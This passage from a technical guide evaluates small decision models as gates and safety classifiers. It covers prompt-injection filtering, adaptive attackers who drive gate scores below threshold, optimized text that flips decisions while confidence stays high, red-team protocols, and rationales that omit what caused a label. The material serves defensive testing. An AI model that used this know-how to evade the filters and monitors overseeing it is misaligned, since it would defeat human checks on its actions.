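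Much of the difference in attacks caught comes from the threshold. Tev1-4B, Clef-flash and the label-likelihood baseline ranked attacks equally well, with an AUROC of 0.996, but at a threshold of 0.5 they caught 70%, 80% and 63% of them, respectively. Many of the attacks they missed still received a higher probability than almost every harmless prompt. A lower threshold, chosen on separate cases, would probably catch many of these attacks with few extra false alarms.

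The models also differed in which attacks they missed. Tev1-4B caught 80% of the attempts to extract a secret but only 60% of the attempts to hijack instructions. The label-likelihood baseline caught 58% of the extraction attempts and 68% of the hijacking attempts. A team should report each class of attack separately, because the mix of attacks in its own traffic will differ from the mix in the test.

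The players wrote the attacks for the game, not to get past these filters, and the attacks didn't change during the test. The test therefore measures how well the models recognize existing attacks, but not what happens when an attacker sees an attempt fail and tries again.

### Screening web pages before another model reads them

Many AI systems search for relevant pages and give them to a language model, which uses them to write an answer. Ghadamyari and Habibi tested whether a decision model can filter out pages that contain instructions aimed at the language model. They built 1,000 questions from public Reddit threads, turned each thread into a web page and added an instruction to it. The instructions asked for harmless changes that a program could check for, such as inserting a marker or changing the subject. The search returned the page containing the instruction for 986 of the questions.

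The gate used Kev-4B to estimate the probability that each page contained instructions for an AI, and dropped the page if that probability exceeded 0.5. The researchers compared it with three defences from earlier work: removing hidden parts of the page, standardizing its characters and asking the language model to cite a source for every sentence. They measured false alarms on 186 difficult harmless pages, which contained instructions for human readers.

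| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Difficult harmless pages dropped |
|---|---|---|
| A warning in the prompt only | 27.9% | none |
| Earlier defences | 13.6% | none |
| Kev-4B gate alone | 16.8% | 2.2% |
| Earlier defences and simple word-based classifier | 10.6% | 1.1% |
| Earlier defences and Kev-4B gate | 5.7% | 2.2% |
| Earlier defences and Kev-4B gate, threshold 0.35 | 2.9% | 27.4% |
| Earlier defences and 70-billion-parameter language model as judge | 0.4% | 18.3% |

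The gate and the earlier defences work better together because they stop different attacks. Cleaning the page removes hidden instructions but leaves visible ones, which the gate can detect. However, one cleaning step repaired instructions that had been too garbled for the language model to follow, which raised the number of successful attacks in that class from 1 to 35 of 109. A team should therefore rerun its attacks after adding a defence, including those that failed before.

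Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.35 halved the number of remaining attacks, but it also dropped 51 harmless pages instead of 4. The harmless pages all came from eight templates, so a few templates crossing the threshold together could explain the increase. For the same reason, the 186 pages are weaker evidence than 186 unrelated pages would be.

The large language model stopped almost every attack, but it wrongly dropped eight times as many difficult pages as Kev-4B did at a threshold of 0.5 and cost about ten times as much. At least 95% of the large language model's scores were exactly 0 or 1, so changing its threshold would have had little effect. Among the decision models, Kev-4B had an AUROC of 0.94, Tev1-4B 0.85 and Laya 0.75, while Von, another small open model, had 0.40, which is worse than guessing.

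The input format also affects the gate's accuracy. Kev-4B's AUROC was 0.87 when it read a page's plain text instead of its HTML. Both versions were cut off at 8,000 characters, and pages without a score passed the gate. A team copying this design should make sure that the language model never receives text the gate hasn't read and that pages without a score don't count as safe.

Pages can also mislead a language model without giving it instructions. In a second test with 200 questions, two thirds of the pages available to the search were clickbait written by a language model, and the share of right answers fell from 84% to 28%. When Kev-4B checked all the available pages before the search chose its top ten, the share was 83%. When it checked only the top ten, there were no good pages to replace the ones it removed, so less than one page per question remained on average, and only 23% of the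 answers were right.

### What happened when the attacker could adapt

Ghadamyari and Habibi ran one small test with an adaptive attacker, which could see the gate's scores and revise the instruction on each of 200 pages up to eight times. Every page ended with a score below 0.35, so the gate would no longer drop any of them for containing instructions. Yet only 3.5% of the revised attacks succeeded, compared with 6.5% of the original ones under the same defences. According to the researchers, the language model no longer obeyed the revised text because the text no longer addressed an AI. Without the gate, 6.5% of the revised attacks succeeded, but a difference of six pages is weak evidence that the gate still helped.

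This result is reassuring only for gates that protect a second model. An attacker using a web page has to get it past the gate and then persuade the language model behind it, and the changes that helped the page pass the gate made the model harder to persuade. Someone submitting a fraudulent refund request only needs the approval gate to answer "approve". For such a gate, the relevant result is that the attacker lowered the score on all 200 pages in at most eight attempts each. The researchers did not test attackers with more attempts or with access to the model's weights.

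### Whether security training helps

*SecJev* tests a different remedy, training decision models on security data. The researchers trained four models, with 0.8 to 9 billion parameters, on 14 tasks, including finding instructions embedded in the output of an agent's tools. Accuracy rose on every task at every size. On embedded instructions from AgentDojo, a public benchmark, the 4-billion-parameter model improved from 73.0% to 98.4%. The smallest model reached 79.8%, which is of little use because always giving the most common answer would have scored 77.5%.

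These test cases came from the same sources as the training data. The researchers also used BIPIA, a collection of injected instructions that was not part of the training, and gave each model four labelled examples with every case. The results for 500 attacks and 500 harmless texts were:

| Model | Attacks missed | Harmless texts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Kev-4B, without security training | 17 | 270 |
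| Ordinary language model with the same security training | 6 | 198 |
| SecJev-4B | 1 | 163 |

Security training reduced both kinds of error, so the claim holds for this new source. Much of the benefit probably comes from the training data, since an ordinary language model trained on it also did better than Kev-4B. But SecJev-4B still flagged about a third of the harmless texts. If 100 of 10,000 texts were attacks, it would catch nearly all of them but also flag about 3,200 harmless texts.

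SecJev's main experiments used attacks fixed in advance, and nobody revised an attack after seeing the model's answer. The researchers note that preventing attacks in a complete system needs a separate evaluation. Until someone runs one, the evidence supports only the claim that security training helps a model recognize more of the known kinds of attack.

General models can also do well on fixed security tests. Wang and Gao (2026), in *JEV as a Judge for Agent Trace Security*, had Jev and four ordinary language models judge 5,219 records of what agents had done. Jev's average F1 score over four benchmarks was 77.8 and the best language model's was 74.1, although each led on two of the benchmarks. Jev returned no valid result for 4.5% of the records, so a program that treats a missing result as "safe" would let those through unchecked.

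### A reversed decision can look certain

Tang and Zheng summarize an experiment by Xu that measured how easily added text changes Jev's decisions. None of the additions changed which answer was correct. Neutral text reversed 2.2% of the decisions Jev had got right. A single addition aimed at a particular wrong option reversed 16.9%, and additions optimized to change the decision reversed 61.4%. Testing a gate with irrelevant padding therefore reveals almost nothing about how it will respond to text written to influence it.

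Many of the reversed decisions had high probabilities. Of every 1,000 originally correct decisions, the optimized additions reversed about 614, and 450 of those ended with a probability of at least 0.7 on the wrong option. A program that sends every answer below 0.7 to a person would have caught only about 164 of the 614.

Because of how the softmax works, added text can reverse a decision and leave the model just as confident as before. Suppose a refund gate gives "refuse" a score of 2 and "approve" a score of 0, which makes the probability of "refuse" 0.88. If added text raises the score for "approve" to 4, the probability of "approve" is also 0.88. The program receives only the final probabilities, so it can't detect that the added text changed the decision. A threshold can catch the case if the added text leaves the probabilities near 0.5, but not if it shifts the scores much further.

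The weakness isn't specific to decision models. Xu tested the same open model with a decision interface and as a plain label-likelihood baseline. Optimized additions reversed 72.6% of decisions with the interface and 64.9% with the baseline, though the two sets of cases differed. Success rates depend heavily on the type of attack. In another study that Tang and Zheng cite, injected instructions aimed at Jev succeeded 1.8% of the time, and 3.5% when the attacker could use its scores. The success rate for a particular gate can't be predicted from either 3.5% or 61.4%.

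A program therefore can't rely on low confidence to decide which manipulated cases to escalate. The decision should also depend on who wrote the text and how much they could gain. For example, the program can send every refund request above a certain amount to a person, however confident the model is. People can also check a random sample of the confident approvals. Passing a case to a stronger model may not help if that model reads the same text. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) argues that developers should treat the model as untrusted and enforce essential rules outside it. For example, a fixed refund limit enforced outside the model applies whatever a customer writes.

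### A test protocol

A team should first list everyone who can write part of the input, which part each of them controls and which answer they would want. This list determines which parts of the input a test attack may change. In a refund gate, for example, the customer controls the message but not the order record, so a test that also alters the order record measures a different risk.

The team can then collect attacks from incident reports, its own logs and public collections, and label each with its general class and source. It should put all attacks from one source in the same set. For each class, it needs difficult harmless cases that share features with the attacks, such as a bug report that quotes an attack, a teacher's question about computer security, or an angry but honest customer's demand for a refund. Real examples are better than templates.

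With the threshold fixed, the team should report the share of attacks allowed and the share of difficult harmless cases blocked, with an interval for each. Either figure alone can be misleading, as *OpenSec* (2026) shows. It tested four ordinary language models as agents that respond to security incidents. Three of them took action to contain an attack in all 40 episodes, but their false positive rates were 90% to 97%.

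In the next test, a red team of people who did not build the gate tries to defeat it. They should work on an isolated copy and pursue harmless goals. The test plan should state in advance how many attempts per case and how many hours they get, and whether they see only the final action or also the probabilities. If the gate uses an open model, the red team should have its weights, because a real attacker can download them. The report should give the success rate after one attempt, after ten, and when the attempts or hours run out.

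The number of attempts matters because an attacker needs only one success. If each attempt works with probability q and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n works is 1 − (1 − q)^n. At 2% per attempt, an attacker with 50 attempts succeeds at least once 64% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, since an attacker learns from each failure, and the true figure may be higher. The earlier rule that no errors in n cases means an error rate of at most about 3/n doesn't apply to a red team, because it assumes a random sample and an attacker looks for the cases where the gate is weakest.

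The team should add successful attacks to the tuning set and can use them to improve the question, the threshold or the other defences. It must then test the changed gate on attacks and difficult harmless cases that nobody used for tuning, preferably written by people who haven't seen the earlier attacks. It should also give a red team a new budget, because a gate that blocks the old attacks may still miss new ones.

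If the red team still succeeds, the team running the gate can make attacks harder by hiding the probabilities from the people whose text the gate judges and by limiting how often they can resubmit a rejected request. It should test these measures with the same red team. The gate should not approve an action on its own if one successful attack could cause an irreversible loss.

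## Comparing with models that reason first

A team unsure whether a decision model is good enough for its gate can compare it with a language model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Reasoning takes seconds instead of milliseconds, and in two tests that ran the same model with and without it, reasoning made decisions 11 and 15 times as expensive. It removes most of the errors on some decisions and makes no clear difference on others.

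### What written reasoning adds

A language model does a limited amount of computation for each token because the text passes through a fixed number of layers. When the model writes, each new token becomes part of its input, so later steps can use any result already written. An open decision model reads the input and scores the options without writing anything, so it has to work out all intermediate results in one pass through the layers.

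Suppose a shop requires approval for a refund if the customer has had three or more refunds in the past twelve months, not counting those caused by the shop's mistakes. The customer's record lists six refunds. A reasoning model can write down the four from the past twelve months, cross off the one the shop caused, count the remaining three and answer "needs approval". Each step is easy once the previous result is written down. A decision model has to filter, apply the exception and count all at once.

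Four kinds of decision depend on intermediate results like these:

- **Counting.** Has this account failed to log in more than five times since Monday?
- **Chained facts.** Did the requester's own manager approve the invoice? The model has to find the requester's department, then its manager, and compare that name with the approver's.
- **Rules with exceptions.** Sale items can't be returned, unless they are faulty, unless the fault was disclosed.
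- **Search.** Can four drivers cover all of tomorrow's deliveries within their working hours?

Tang and Zheng cite earlier research in which forcing a language model to answer immediately lowered its accuracy on tasks that benefit from written intermediate steps. But a decision model can apply some rules without writing out steps. In tests by Sharma and colleagues, Jev correctly judged all 300 requests against three to five policy clauses. The number of steps that depend on one another probably affects accuracy more than whether the question contains a rule.

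TypeSafe's list of limits covers two of the four kinds. According to Tech Trenches, the company warns that Jev 1.13 does not count reliably and loses accuracy on questions that require several linked facts.

The newsletter also describes a test of search using 3-SAT, a standard logic problem. A 3-SAT formula is a list of conditions such as "A is true, or B is true, or C is false". It is satisfiable if some choice of true and false for the letters meets every condition. With 20 letters there are about a million possible choices, so a solver tries one value, follows its consequences and goes back when two conditions conflict. Jev called every formula in the test satisfiable. Its average probability changed by only 0.026 as the true share of satisfiable formulas went from none to all, so a threshold could barely separate satisfiable formulas from unsatisfiable ones. This is a single evaluation,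 and few gates solve logic problems, but planning deliveries or staff shifts has a similar structure. An ordinary solver program is a better tool for such planning than either kind of model.

Evidence closer to everyday use comes from judging, where a model picks the better of two responses. Rafe and Das describe a study by Li and others in which Jev fell further behind a stronger judge when a judgment required checking a multi-step derivation. Reasoning may not explain the whole gap, because the two judges may differ in other ways. But a team that tests only simple judgments would underestimate the gap.

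A program can often supply the intermediate results itself. For the refund rule, it can select the past year's refunds from the database, ask the decision model about each one, "Did the shop's mistake cause this refund?", and count the yes answers in code. Tech Trenches reports that one engineer used this approach on a gate for 130 shell commands, splitting a vague judgment into separate questions, and cut false positives from 14.5% to 1.8%. In a test of choosing skills for a task with several parts, restructuring the questions raised the share of correct top choices from 9% to 81%. The engineer did not try the split questions on a language model or a conventional classifier, so the results show that splitting helps Jev, but not that Jev is the best model for split questions.

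### The same model with reasoning off and on

The clearest measurement of what reasoning adds compares one model with and without it. Li and Wagle let Qwen3.5-4B reason before it answered the 231 public JevBench questions, cut the reasoning off at a fixed number of tokens, and then read the probabilities of the options the same way as without reasoning. The costs are their estimates.

| Reasoning limit (tokens) | 48 easy questions | 72 standard questions | 111 hard questions | All | Cost per million decisions |
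|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 100% | 94.4% | 64.9% | 81.4% | $30 |
| 512 | 100% | 100% | 68.5% | 84.8% | $137 |
| 1,024 | 100% | 98.6% | 78.4% | 89.2% | $194 |
| 2,048 | 100% | 98.6% | 83.8% | 91.8% | $287 |
| 4,096 | 100% | 98.6% | 90.1% | 94.8% | $450 |

With the highest limit, the model's errors on hard questions fell from 39 to 11. It then matched the much larger GPT-5.6 Sol, which got 94.4% right without reasoning and cost $2,477 per million decisions.

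Reasoning did not help when it was limited to 256 tokens. Accuracy was 80.5%, because the model used its first tokens to restate the task. A team that tests reasoning with a tight limit could therefore wrongly conclude that its gate doesn't need reasoning. Even 4,096 tokens were sometimes too few, since 11 of the 12 remaining errors came from reasoning that the limit had cut off. Questions that combine dates and numbers were still the hardest, with 5 of 15 correct without reasoning and 9 with it.

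Reasoning first makes decisions much slower. The model needs two sequential passes without reasoning and about 1,800 at the highest token limit, because it writes its reasoning one token at a time. On the unoptimized test setup, the median time per decision rose from 0.2 seconds without reasoning to about 20 seconds at a limit of 1,024 tokens.

### Why ties on easy tests prove little

The model got all 48 easy questions right without reasoning, so reasoning could not improve its score there. On the easy and standard questions together, it got 116 of 120 right without reasoning and 119 with it. If JevBench consisted only of these questions, it would make reasoning look like a waste of money. Tang and Zheng found that several early papers reporting that Jev matches a language model also used tests that were too easy to show a difference, because both models scored close to perfect.

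A random sample of a gate's traffic can also hide the difference. Suppose 5% of cases need several steps, and reasoning raises accuracy on them by 25 percentage points. Overall accuracy then rises by 1.25 points, or five cases in a sample of 400, which is easy to mistake for chance. If those five cases are large refunds, they may matter more than all the others. A team should therefore collect extra cases of the four kinds listed above and report the results on them separately.

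A high score on public questions can also mislead. JevBench has another 308 questions that its makers have not released. Jev gets 86.6% of the public questions right but only 36.7% of the unreleased ones, where guessing would get about 29%. In Li and Wagle's overview, the other decision models with scores on both sets drop about as far. The unreleased questions may be much harder, or developers may have tuned their models to the public ones. Li and Wagle tested reasoning only on the public questions, so we don't know how much it would help on the unreleased ones.

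### Reasoning guards

A reasoning guard is a safety classifier that writes a chain of thought before it gives its label. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two such open-weight models, with 120 billion and 20 billion parameters. A developer sends the model a written policy and the content to classify, and the model returns its conclusion and reasoning.

Developers can change a reasoning guard's policy by editing the text, without retraining the model, as they can with a decision model. A reasoning guard also produces intermediate steps, which should help with long policies full of exceptions, and a rationale that a reviewer can read. Developers can set the reasoning effort to low, medium or high, according to an OpenAI technical report.

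OpenAI tested the models on several policies at once and counted an answer as right only if the labels for all the policies were right. This is a strict test, because a model that is right 90% of the time on each of four independent policies would pass only 66% of the time. Both guards did better on it than gpt-5-thinking, a far larger general model. They were slightly ahead of gpt-5-thinking on a moderation dataset that OpenAI published in 2022, and slightly behind it on ToxicChat, a public set of messages to a chatbot. The announcement gives no figures for these differences or for response times. The technical report's safety figures don't help, because they describe how the models behave as chatbots, which OpenAI says is not their intended use.

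OpenAI says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still be more accurate than models that reason first, and that reasoning is too slow and takes too much computing power to run on everything a large platform publishes. In some recent launches, OpenAI used up to 16% of its total computing power for safety reasoning.

OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) offers ready-made policies for protecting teenagers, written as prompts for gpt-oss-safeguard. A team can give the same policy text to a decision model and compare its results with those of gpt-oss-safeguard, as long as the text fits the decision model's input limit.

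### Why the probability after reasoning is a poor guide

Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026) report results for newer, smaller guards in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*. They trained three sizes of Qwen3 to label prompts as safe or unsafe, using 500 examples from OpenAI's 2022 moderation dataset. One version learned to give the label directly. Another was trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward for reaching the right label after reasoning. The table shows accuracy and calibration error on the rest of the dataset. The last column shows a variant they designed to be less overconfident.

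| Model size | Direct label | Reasoning first | Reasoning first, with calibration training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 83.7%, error 0.035 | 87.8%, error 0.122 | 88.6%, error 0.087 |
| 4 billion | 87.5%, error 0.053 | 89.0%, error 0.110 | 89.6%, error 0.071 |
| 8 billion | 88.1%, error 0.039 | 88.8%, error 0.107 | 88.5%, error 0.071 |

The reasoning versions were more accurate, but their lead shrank from 4.1 points in the smallest model to 0.7 in the largest. On XSTest, a set of safe and unsafe prompts that the models had not been trained on, the largest model was 0.6 points less accurate with reasoning. The two versions were trained differently, so these differences reflect the training method as well as the reasoning.

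The reasoning versions also had calibration errors about two to three and a half times as large as those of the direct versions. The models already had this problem before any fine-tuning. When Yaldiz and colleagues had them reason about each question 64 times, at least 94% of the final labels had a probability above 0.99, whether or not they were right. Reinforcement learning could only reward answers like these, and almost none of them were cautious.

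The researchers explained this by swapping reasoning between cases. For example, they took a case that the model had labelled "safe" and replaced its reasoning with reasoning from a case that had ended in "unsafe". The model changed its label in 92% to 100% of cases, and the probability of the new label was again close to 1. The probability of the label therefore shows how clearly the written reasoning points to that label, not how likely the reasoning is to be right.

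If a model gives nearly every answer a probability close to 1, its calibration error is about the same as its error rate. The 8-billion-parameter reasoning model was wrong on 11.2% of the moderation cases and had a calibration error of 0.107. Whenever such a model becomes more accurate, its calibration error falls, even though its probabilities remain useless for picking out doubtful cases. This may partly explain why Li and Wagle found a lower calibration error with reasoning (0.042) than without it (0.057). For a gate with a threshold, coverage at an acceptable error rate is a better check.

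The calibration training in the last column of the table changes the target for the final label. It trains the model to spread its probability evenly over the options when it has reached a wrong label, and to keep the probability high when the label is right. This removed about a third of the calibration error with almost no loss of accuracy, but the direct versions were still better calibrated. A team that can't retrain its model can have it reason through the same case several times and count how often each label comes out, but it has to pay for every run.

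The swap test shows that the label follows the written reasoning, but it doesn't show why the model wrote that reasoning. For example, a refund request that mentions the customer's important job might lead a model to read the policy generously, but an employee who reads the rationale would see only the policy argument. A team can test for this by changing a detail that should not matter, such as the customer's name or job, and running the case again. If the label changes and neither rationale mentions the detail, the rationales have left out what caused the change. A rationale can help a team find a misread clause, but it doesn't prove that the decision was sound.

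### Eight decision models against language models and classifiers

Rafe and Das made the broadest comparison under matched conditions. They sent the same requests to eight decision models and four open language models, and scored trained classifiers on the same cases. The tasks were 2,000 workflow decisions from typed-decisions, 600 intent requests from CLINC-150, and four social-science tasks with about 500 cases each. In the social-science tasks, the models had to predict whether a discussion would turn into a personal attack, or judge whether a speaker holds a position of power, which of six emotions a post expresses, or how polite a request is.

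The researchers got answers from the language models in different ways. "Likelihood" means they used the probability the model gave to each option's short name. "Written" means the model wrote a structured reply with a probability for each option. "Reasoning" means the model wrote up to 8,192 tokens of reasoning before giving the same kind of reply. All figures are percentages of correct answers.

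| Model | Workflows | Intents | Attack | Power | Emotion | Politeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 73.2 | 91.3 | 55.8 | 60.8 | 50.4 | 65.7 |
| Kev-9B | 71.2 | 85.0 | 53.0 | 59.4 | 52.8 | 47.6 |
| Nimble-9B | 68.5 | 86.0 | 55.6 | 55.4 | 51.4 | 51.6 |
| this-that-model-1.0 | 59.7 | 86.3 | 51.6 | 53.0 | 80.5 | 41.4 |
| decider-2b | 58.8 | 86.0 | 51.4 | 53.4 | 80.3 | 46.4 |
| Kev-0.8B | 45.1 | 68.5 | 53.0 | 52.0 | 51.6 | 47.6 |
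| Laya (English) | 36.6 | refused | 56.8 | 50.8 | 50.4 | 37.3 |
| Laya (multilingual) | 34.9 | 0.5 | 55.2 | 48.2 | 39.6 | 36.5 |
| Gemma-4-31B, likelihood | 74.2 | 94.0 | 58.8 | 61.2 | 47.4 | 66.1 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, likelihood | 73.3 | 91.2 | 53.4 | 61.8 | 46.4 | 65.9 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, reasoning | 72.1 | 92.8 | 54.2 | 63.4 | 51.8 | 64.5 |
| Mistral-Small-24B, likelihood | 65.5 | 78.2 | 57.4 | 58.0 | 45.4 | 68.9 |
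| Qwen3-14B, written | 68.0 | 72.8 | 55.4 | 57.6 | 46.4 | 65.3 |
| DeBERTa-v3-large, trained on each task | 79.3 | 95.3 | 59.2 | 58.6 | 93.8 | 72.9 |
| Small embedding classifier, trained on each task | 70.2 | 94.8 | 52.8 | 59.2 | 67.5 | 58.0 |
| Zero-shot classifier | 41.1 | 50.7 | 51.4 | 51.4 | 65.1 | 40.0 |

Jev was the most accurate decision model on workflows and intents, although its lead over Kev-9B on workflows could be due to chance. decider-2b and this-that-model-1.0 had an advantage on intents and emotions because their training data included those datasets. Both versions of Laya did worse on workflows than always giving the most common answer, which would have been right 47% of the time.

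Reasoning changed Qwen3.6-27B's scores little. Its score fell 1.2 points on workflows and rose 1.6 points on intents, where the gain amounts to about ten more right answers out of 600. With or without reasoning, it did not differ from Jev by more than chance on these two tasks. Its largest gain was 5.4 points on emotions. On two further tests, Qwen with reasoning got 60.6% right on GoEmotions and 82.5% on Banking77, compared with 60.4% and 82.1% for Jev.

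These results don't contradict the large gain on hard JevBench questions, because intermediate steps help with few of these tasks. Matching a request to an intent is mostly recognition. The text of a discussion may give no sign of whether it will turn into an attack. The workflow labels come from a small language model, so an answer better than that model's counts as an error.

Nearly all of the apparent benefit of reasoning came from better formatting. Qwen's written replies got 92.8% of the intents right with reasoning and 68.3% without it, a gap of 24.5 points. In 160 of the 600 replies without reasoning, Qwen wrote the option's name followed by its description, which the program reading the answers could not interpret. When the researchers accepted these replies, accuracy without reasoning rose to 90.7%.

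The way the probabilities were obtained also affected how useful they were. At an error rate of 5%, Qwen could decide 42% of the workflow cases using likelihoods, 10% using probabilities it wrote after reasoning, and 4% using probabilities it wrote without reasoning. The gap therefore came from having the model write its probabilities, not from reasoning. A team that needs a threshold should be wary of probabilities a model writes in its reply.

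When labels were available, training a classifier was usually the best option. DeBERTa-v3-large, an encoder with fewer than half a billion parameters, had the highest accuracy on five of the six tasks and answered in about 58 milliseconds. Part of its lead on workflows may come from learning patterns specific to the small model that produced the labels. On intents, where the labels come from the dataset's own categories, even a simple classifier built on ready-made text embeddings did better than Jev. The older zero-shot classifier, which needs no labels, did much worse than most decision models on workflows and intents.

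On workflows, a thousand decisions cost $0.008 with Jev, $0.022 with Gemma answering by likelihood, $0.058 with Qwen answering by likelihood, and $0.62 with Qwen when it reasoned first. The figures for the open models assume fixed hourly prices for graphics cards and fully used hardware, so a team with light traffic would pay more per decision.

### Eighteen social-science tasks

A wider study of social-science labelling is less favourable to Jev. Rafe and Das report that Ibrahim and Zaki (2026) compared Jev and several open decision models with 19 language models on 18 tasks. Jev trailed the best language model on most tasks, but it cost less and was better calibrated than most of its competitors.

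Comparing Jev with the best of the nineteen language models on each task puts Jev at a disadvantage, because nobody knows in advance which model will score highest. Suppose all nineteen were equally good and averaged 65% on a task with 500 cases. If their errors were independent, the highest score would be about 69% by chance alone. A team that must choose one language model for all its questions should therefore expect a smaller advantage over Jev than this comparison suggests.

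Rafe and Das used the same question wording for their four social-science tasks, and Jev's accuracy on attacks, power and emotions was within 1.4 points of what Ibrahim and Zaki found. Rafe and Das found no language model that was significantly more accurate than Jev on these tasks. However, they tested only open models with 14 to 31 billion parameters, whereas Ibrahim and Zaki also tested a frontier model. Whether Jev or the language model is more accurate can therefore depend on which language model is tested.

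Ibrahim and Zaki also tested a small open model trained with an imitation of TypeSafe's method. Tang and Zheng report that this training raised the model's F1 score by about eight points, which is less than the gap between the model and larger ones without such training. Size may therefore matter more than special training when a team chooses an open model for this kind of labelling.

### Setting up a fair comparison

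Claims from companies often leave out what a reader would need to judge them. A Vercel engineer told TechCrunch that the company had replaced an OpenAI language model with Jev for checking commands, and that the answers came 5 to 18 times faster and were more accurate. Vercel published neither the accuracy measure nor the test cases, as Tech Trenches points out. A team can make a more informative comparison on its own cases:

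1. **Give every model the same cases and the same policy text.** If the reasoning model reads a two-page policy and the decision model reads a one-sentence definition, the test compares the texts as well as the models.
2. **Add a label-likelihood baseline on the same base model.** This shows what the decision training contributes. Kev-9B got 14.9 points more than its base model on workflows and 12.2 more on intents. The baseline should score short option names, because scoring the full descriptions lowered one base model's accuracy on intents from 78.2% to 10.5%.
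3. **Train a classifier if there are enough labels.** Start with a simple one on text embeddings, which takes little work. If it beats both kinds of model and the labels rarely change, the team may not need either.
4. **Switch reasoning on and off in one model.** Read the answer the same way in both modes. Allow at least 1,000 tokens of reasoning, and count how often the limit cuts it off.
5. **Count unreadable replies separately.** A formatting problem is usually easy to fix, while a wrong decision may not be.
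6. **Compare at the same operating point.** If the reasoning guard wrongly flags 2% of harmless requests, set the decision model's threshold so that it also flags 2%, and then compare the shares of attacks caught. Choose the threshold on separate cases.
7. **Calculate a paired interval.** Look only at the cases on which the two models disagree about the answer.
8. **Compare costs per correct decision.** Include the reasoning tokens, failed requests and repeated runs.

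Step 2 can also separate the effect of the interface from the effect of training. In a study of scam calls that Tang and Zheng summarize, researchers trained the same 4-billion-parameter model in two ways. Its AUROC was 0.972 when trained with a decision interface and 0.950 when trained to write its answer, with the label's probability used as the score. After correction, the calibration errors were the same.

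For step 7, suppose both models answer n cases. Let b be the number that only the reasoning model gets right, and c the number that only the decision model gets right. The difference in accuracy is (b − c)/n, and its 95% interval is roughly

(b − c)/n ± 1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

In Li and Wagle's test, reasoning with a limit of 512 tokens corrected 17 wrong answers and made 9 right answers wrong. The net gain is 8 of 231 questions, or 3.5 points, with an interval from −0.8 to 7.8, so it could be chance. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, reasoning corrected 35 answers and made 4 wrong, a gain of 13.4 points with an interval from 8.4 to 18.4. If several questions concern the same email or invoice, the formula makes the interval too narrow, because their errors tend to occur together. Rafe and Das avoided this by resampling whole cases instead of single questions.

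Two models can differ in quality even when the interval for the difference between them includes zero. The interval for Kev-9B and Jev on workflows ran from 4.0 points in Jev's favour to 0.1 in Kev-9B's. A team should decide beforehand how large a loss it would accept. If the limit is 2 points, this result doesn't justify replacing Jev with Kev-9B, because the interval includes losses of up to 4.0 points.

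For step 8, a team calculates the cost of a thousand correct decisions by dividing the cost of a thousand decisions by the share that are right. On Rafe and Das's workflows, the result was about one cent with Jev, eight cents with Qwen by likelihood and 86 cents with Qwen and reasoning. Cheap models always do better on this measure when accuracies are close, so the team should also calculate the cost of each error that reasoning avoids. On JevBench, reasoning with the highest limit cost $420 more per million decisions and avoided about 134,000 errors, or roughly a third of a cent per error. If a wrong decision wastes even one minute of an employee's time, reasoning is worth the money on questions like those. On the workflows, Qwen cost more with reasoning than by likelihood and made slightly more errors.

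## Sending doubtful cases to a stronger model

A team doesn't have to use one model for every case. If a reasoning model is more accurate but too slow or expensive to run on everything, the decision model can settle the cases it is sure about and pass on the rest. This arrangement is called a cascade, and it has three steps:

1. The decision model answers the question, and the program reads the probability of the top option.
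2. If that probability reaches the threshold, the program acts on the answer.
3. Otherwise, the program sends the case to the stronger model and acts on that model's answer instead.

The stronger model usually doesn't receive the decision model's answer. Including that answer would give it more information, but would also make its errors depend on the decision model's errors.

The decision model runs on every case, and the stronger model runs only on escalated cases. If the two models cost c₁ and c₂ per case and the program escalates a share e of the cases, the average cost per case is c₁ + e × c₂. The cascade is cheaper than the stronger model alone only if e is below 1 − c₁/c₂. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, a thousand judgments cost $0.044 with Jev and $12.18 with GPT-6 Astra, so a cascade of the two saves money if it escalates less than about 99.6% of cases.

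A cascade saves little when the two models' prices are close. On the workflow questions that Rafe and Das tested, Gemma-4-31B read by likelihood cost less than three times as much as Jev. A cascade that sent 20% of cases from Jev to Gemma would save less than $10 per million decisions, so a team might prefer to run Gemma on all of them.

### Choosing a model before any model answers

Model routing also divides the work between a cheap and an expensive model, but the program chooses the model before either has tried the case. *Decision-Centric Design for LLM Systems* (Sun, 2026) describes this as a choice based on features of the request and each model's price, speed and likely quality. A cascade can also use the first model's confidence in the answer it gave. Routing, however, avoids paying and waiting for an answer that the program then discards. This matters when the cheap model is an ordinary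 language model that takes a second or more to reply, but much less when it is a decision model.

Suppose 300 of 1,000 requests are hard. The cheap and the strong model both get 95% of the easy requests right, but on the hard ones the cheap model gets 50% right and the strong one 90%. A router flags 80% of the hard requests and 10% of the easy ones as hard.

| Plan | Right answers | Calls to the strong model |
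|---|---|---|
| Cheap model only | 815 | 0 |
| Router | 911 | 310 |
| Strong model only | 935 | 1,000 |

The router keeps 97% of the strong model's quality (911/935) and avoids 69% of the calls to it. The 97% overstates how much the router adds, because the cheap model alone would keep 87%. A stricter measure is the share of the quality gap between the two models that the router closes, which is (911 − 815) / (935 − 815), or 80%.

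Sending 70 easy requests to the strong model only cost extra money, but sending 60 hard requests to the cheap model produced 24 additional wrong answers, and the program gets no signal that they are wrong. A team should count the two kinds of routing error separately and weight each by the harm it does.

There is little evidence yet on decision models as routers of this kind. Tang and Zheng summarize a study by Abbasi and others of routing for coding agents. Jev's labels matched the researchers' own tags in 63% to 82% of about 109 cases. The reported 13.8% saving came from a simulation that used list prices, and the researchers took response times from vendors instead of measuring them.

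### How accurate the combination is

If the decision model settles a share a of the cases, the accuracy of a cascade is

accuracy = a × (decision model's accuracy on accepted cases) + (1 − a) × (stronger model's accuracy on escalated cases)

Suppose the decision model handles 70% of cases itself, gets 96% of those right, and sends the rest to a stronger model. If the stronger model gets 90% of its cases right, overall accuracy is 0.7 × 0.96 + 0.3 × 0.90 = 94.2%. If it gets only 75% right, overall accuracy is 89.7%.

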